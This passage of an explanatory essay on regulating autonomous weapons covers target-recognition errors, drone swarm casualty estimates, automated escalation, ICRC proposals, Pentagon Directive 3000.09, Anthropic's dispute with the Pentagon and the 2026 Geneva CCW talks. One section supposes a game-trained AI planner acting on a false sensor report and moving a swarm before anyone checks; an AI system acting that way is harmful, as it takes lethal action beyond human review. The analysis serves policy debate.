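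The moral argument also doesn't exactly fit the ICRC's proposed ban, which would cover weapons that attack people directly but allow some that attack tanks, even though a tank usually has three or four people inside. If being killed by a machine's decision is an insult to human dignity, that applies to a tank's crew too. The ban's distinction between tanks and people makes more sense if it is based on how reliably a weapon can recognize a lawful target. A tank remains a military objective from launch to impact, while a soldier can become a protected person in seconds. In the ICRC's example, sensors may register much the same movement when a soldier lays down a rifle to surrender and when he prepares to shoulder it.

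### Attackers who do not care whom they kill

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, worries more about people who ignore the law than about armies that try to obey it. An autonomous weapon needs no pilot, so a small group could launch as many as it could afford. Russell calls such weapons scalable weapons of mass destruction, and said in a 2021 BBC lecture that a shipping container could hold a million small lethal drones.

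Poor recognition is a minor handicap for an attacker who wants to kill many people and doesn't have to tell civilians from soldiers. If the software mistakes a dustbin for a person, the attacker loses only a drone. Suppose that the software finds a person half the time and the drone then kills that person 40% of the time. Ten thousand drones would kill about 2,000 people, and an attacker who wanted 4,000 deaths could launch twice as many. If each pilot could fly only one drone at a time, an attack with 10,000 piloted drones would need 10,000 trained pilots or a great deal of time.

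Ten quadcopters reportedly made only a few hits near Bakhmut, which is far from mass destruction. But that test took place in about 2024, and front-line soldiers hide better than people in a market. Batteries, weather, jamming and defences would also reduce the toll of a large attack. Russell's figure of a million drones is a calculation about volume, and nobody is known to have built a swarm near that size.

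A treaty can restrict the companies and armies from which terrorists would obtain weapons, even though, as critics point out, terrorists themselves would ignore it. The chemical weapons treaty has not stopped every poison gas attack, but it makes buying a finished chemical weapon very difficult. Drones are harder to control because their motors, cameras and computers all have civilian uses. A ban would probably do more to prevent mass production of ready-made weapons than to stop someone from assembling a few dozen.

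Better target recognition makes a careful army's attacks less dangerous to civilians, but it also helps an attacker who wants to kill a particular ethnic group or everyone in a certain uniform. This gives governments a reason to regulate autonomous weapons while recognition is still poor.

### Fast plans built on false reports

A game-trained planner connected to a bad sensor could spread one mistake across many weapons. If the sensor falsely reported a missile launcher, a person might send one drone to look. A planner that treated the report as fact, as an agent trained in StarCraft II would, could move a whole swarm, redirect artillery and leave another sector undefended before anyone checked the report.

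The danger grows if the other side also responds automatically. Suppose that each strike provokes an average of $m$ strikes in return. After $n$ rounds, one mistaken strike has led to a total of

$$1 + m + m^2 + \dots + m^n$$

strikes. When $m$ is 0.5, the total never exceeds 2. When $m$ is 1.2, it keeps growing, and the speed of the exchange becomes decisive. If each response takes 30 seconds, ten minutes allows 20 rounds and about 225 strikes. If an officer takes five minutes over each response, there is time for only two rounds and fewer than four strikes. Bad sensors can also increase $m$, because they may mistake debris or a flock of birds for a further attack.

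Paul Scharre has compared this risk to the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when automated trading helped drive American share prices down sharply within minutes. Prices began to recover after an exchange's safety system paused trading in one important contract for five seconds, but two armies at war have no equivalent system above them that could impose a pause.

Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues report in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) that the speed of autonomous systems led to unintended escalation in a wargame at RAND, the American research organisation. One game with invented forces can show how this might happen but not how likely it is. Automation may also calm some crises, since a government has less reason to retaliate for the loss of a boat if no sailors were aboard.

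Some weapons are useful only because they are fast. A ship's crew with ten seconds to stop a missile has no time to deliberate, so a rule that slowed every autonomous weapon would lead to deaths. A more sensible rule would allow immediate defence against an incoming missile but require a person to approve any strike on the place that launched it.

### Limits on targets, places and time

Governments can deal with recognition errors in several ways, and most proposals combine them.

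| Remedy | What it does about recognition errors | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Limiting the types of target | Leaves the weapon only objects that sensors recognise fairly well | Decoys and similar-looking vehicles |
| Excluding places with civilians | Removes most of the people and objects it could wrongly attack | Civilians arrive, or soldiers surrender |
| Limiting time and number of strikes | Gives it fewer chances to make a mistake | The first strike may be the mistake |
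| Requiring human approval | Adds knowledge that is not in the picture | The link fails, or the person trusts the machine |
| Testing before use | Measures the errors | The place or the enemy's tactics change |

The effect of limits on place and time is easy to estimate. Let $\rho$ be the number of civilian vehicles per square kilometre, $A$ the area that the weapon searches, $r$ the number of further vehicles that arrive each hour, $T$ the time in hours and $f$ the false-positive rate. If the weapon examines every vehicle once and has enough ammunition, the expected number of wrongful attacks is

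$$E = f(\rho A + rT).$$

If a search area contains four vehicles per square kilometre, another 20 arrive by road every hour, and the false-positive rate is 1%, a swarm that searches 100 square kilometres for six hours would make about five wrongful attacks. A swarm that searches 5 square kilometres around the same road for ten minutes would make 0.23, or roughly one every four missions.

Such limits are useful even when nobody knows the real error rate. If $f$ is 3%, the large search leads to nearly 16 wrongful attacks and the small one to 0.7. If no civilian vehicles are present and none can arrive, the expected number of wrongful attacks is zero whatever $f$ is. This is the best argument for the ICRC's proposal to restrict autonomous weapons to situations without civilians. People still have to establish that the area is free of civilians, which is also a perception problem, but they can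 work on it for days beforehand.

The ICRC would also limit targets to things that are military by nature, such as tanks, fighter jets, warships and military radars. A hotel or a civilian truck is a military objective only while soldiers use it, so its status can change between launch and attack. Such targets would also be harder to recognize, because a weapon looking for utility trucks that soldiers had taken over might find similar trucks full of fleeing families.

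The war in Ukraine suggests that a rule allowing autonomous weapons to attack only tanks would put many valuable targets off limits to them, because both sides there depend heavily on civilian-type vehicles for supplies. Armies could still attack those trucks with the drones that are most common today. The ICRC does not count a weapon as autonomous merely because it locks on to a target that a person has chosen, so the rule would apply only when the drone chose the target itself.

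The ICRC says its proposals reflect what most armies already do. Many autonomous weapons stay in one place, almost all have a person watching who can intervene, and armies use them mainly against missiles, radars and ships. This describes a gun like the Phalanx well, but it is a much poorer description of the Russian drones that apparently searched for propane tanks in Zaporizhzhia. The longer such attacks continue, the harder it will be to present the proposed limits as existing practice.

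### A person looking at the same picture

Requiring a person to approve each attack may do little to solve the problem of recognition, because the person may see only the same warm patch among the leaves. Suppose a supervisor approves 95% of the drone's correct reports of a tank and 80% of the false ones, because the picture is too poor to reveal the mistake. Approval then raises the chance that the vehicle behind the hedge is a tank from 47% to only 51%.

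A supervisor adds much more by knowing things the camera can't show. If intelligence reports suggest that one vehicle in a hundred in the area is a tank, rather than the one in ten the software assumes, the same tank detection has only about a 7% chance of being correct. The supervisor might also know that it is harvest time, or that a friendly unit is lost nearby.

The Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov used this sort of knowledge on 26 September 1983, when an early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. He had no better data than the computer had. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, knew that the system was new, and reported a false alarm. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had misled the satellites.

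Petrov had minutes to make one decision. If 100 drones each report a possible target every ten minutes, a person supervising all of them has six seconds per report. The supervisor can do little more than accept the software's output or stop everything.

People also tend to trust machines too much in some circumstances and too little in others. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn describe an experiment in which 9,000 adults in nine countries identified aircraft, sometimes with advice from an AI system or another person. Those who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this overreliance levelled off among those who knew most. The participants were not trained operators, but the result suggests that a short briefing on a new weapon could lead its supervisors to trust it too much.

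Training and screen design can both help. If the supervisor has to write down what the object is before seeing the software's answer, the two judgements are more nearly independent. This takes longer, and it can't help when a decoy is good enough to fool both the person and the software.

Human approval also depends on a radio link, which the enemy may jam. The ICRC wants users to be able to monitor a weapon and switch it off. Where they can't, the ICRC would require an effective mechanism to destroy or disable the weapon, so that it doesn't keep searching once it no longer serves its purpose. It warns that an automatic shut-off alone does not satisfy the duty to take precautions.

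### Testing and approval in the United States

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 relies mostly on testing and review. The January 2023 version requires commanders and operators to be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". An officer may exercise that judgment by deciding where, when and against what to launch the weapon, so a person need not approve each attack.

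Developers have to test the hardware and software in realistic conditions, including "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". For a recogniser, those countermeasures ought to include nets, decoys and fresh paint. The weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intends. If it can't, it has to stop or get further instructions from an operator. When engineers change the software, they have to test it again to make sure its safety features still work.

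Most new autonomous weapons also need senior approval twice. Before development formally begins, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering review the plan with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A second review takes place before the weapon enters service, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the one for research and engineering. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for urgent military need.

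Some weapons are exempt, including semi-autonomous ones and supervised systems that defend ships and bases against sudden attacks too large or too fast for people to counter. The 2023 version added supervised systems that defend uncrewed vehicles. The exemptions make some sense given the perception gap, since incoming missiles are relatively easy to recognise and an operator has usually chosen the target of a semi-autonomous weapon. But the case for exempting semi-autonomous weapons depends on how well the operator can see the target.

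Outsiders can't easily judge whether the process is as strict as it looks on paper, because the Pentagon does not publish the error rates it accepts and the directive sets no maximum. Testing a weapon against last year's decoys may also be a poor guide to how it will handle next year's. The ICRC asks for a new legal review whenever machine learning changes how a weapon selects or attacks targets, and a recogniser in Ukraine might need retraining every few weeks. Reviewers could use a standard set of tests instead of starting again each time, but they would have to keep adding tests for the enemy's latest countermeasures.

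The update the White House ordered in 2026 may change these rules while the Pentagon is expanding its use of such weapons. The Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in October, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

The Pentagon wanted permission to use Anthropic's Claude models for all lawful purposes. In February 2026, Anthropic insisted, as a condition of sale, on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on 26 February that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, but that today's leading AI systems were "simply not reliable enough" to power them. He said that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on making them more reliable and that the Pentagon had not accepted.

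Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department did not want to use AI for weapons that operate without human involvement, but would not let a company dictate how it made operational decisions. The two sides may therefore have disagreed less about present plans than about who should have the final say. The wording "all lawful purposes" still mattered because it would have included fully autonomous weapons, which Directive 3000.09 permits if they pass its review.

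The next day, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to label the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic sued in March. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures later that month, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a designation made under a separate law.

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon. It said that its models would run only in the cloud, not on devices such as drones, and argued that this would keep them out of fully autonomous weapons. Running only in the cloud is an obstacle to using the models in a drone under jamming, but less of an obstacle for a weapon with a good link, since a model in a data centre could select a target and send it to the weapon.

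Amodei's claim about reliability was reasonable for general-purpose models. Nine months later, Claude Fable 5.2 was still inconsistent on many of the picture questions in *Humanity's First Exam*. But a drone that looks for tanks doesn't need a model like Claude. The Molniya apparently ran its software on a small Nvidia computer. A company can keep its own model out of a weapon by refusing to sell it, but much simpler detectors remain available to anyone.

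Anthropic's position was also narrower than the ICRC's. Amodei objected to fully autonomous weapons for now because they were not reliable enough and lacked proper oversight, but he did not call them wrong in principle. Better models and safeguards would resolve his objection but not the UN's moral objection.

### The Geneva conference of November 2026

The 128 parties to the CCW met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November to decide whether to start negotiating a treaty. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed talks on a binding agreement. JURIST reports that Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups that wants new law to keep the use of force under human control, counted 98 states as supporting such an agreement or open to negotiating one. This count probably overstates support, since a state that is open to talks may still reject the result.

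The CCW decides by consensus, so in practice any one country can block an agreement. Russia objected to the agenda on the first day and kept out observers, including the European Union, so delegates continued informally. According to Stanciuc, the United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules. France wanted a document with binding and non-binding parts, while Germany preferred an "international instrument" to a binding protocol.

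The text grew weaker as the week went on. The most detailed account is Løvold (2026), *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, so his judgements are partisan, but his main facts agree with the news agencies'. By Thursday evening, the main parts of the proposal were in square brackets, which usually mark disagreement. On Friday, delegates considered a "framework protocol", though few seemed to know what that was. At about two on Saturday morning, the draft included a proposal to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, the draft used "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer included "prohibitions and restrictions".

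Under the final decision, the CCW's expert group will work on an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide later whether it should be binding. Russia maintained that existing law already governs these weapons and cited an earlier paper in which it asked for humanitarian concerns to be balanced against defence interests. If the experts produce a binding text in 2028, Russia or the United States can still block it.

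Reactions depended largely on what people had expected. In ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the decision a "significant achievement" but conceded the glass was either half full or half empty. Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate". A diplomat quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* thought a binding protocol at least remained possible. The ICRC, which had wanted binding rules within a year, said it regretted the result.

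These accounts describe delegates arguing about whether existing law was sufficient and whether new rules should be binding, but not about how accurately weapons recognise their targets. Yet the text removed on the last night would have covered most of the practical remedies for poor recognition, such as limits on targets, places and time. The experts can put those limits back into their draft, but their mandate does not require them to.

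*Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that some campaigners were calling for talks outside the CCW before the conference ended. The treaties banning anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions were both negotiated outside it. The United States and Russia joined neither treaty, but the treaties still changed what many other armies buy and use.

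The ICRC's preferred precedent is the 1995 ban on blinding laser weapons, which governments agreed within the CCW before armies had used such weapons widely. The ban was easy to obey because no army had to give up a weapon it relied on. It is too late for an early ban on autonomous weapons that attack radars and missiles, which armies have used widely for decades. An early ban may still work for autonomous weapons that target people, if the reported attacks in Ukraine remain rare.
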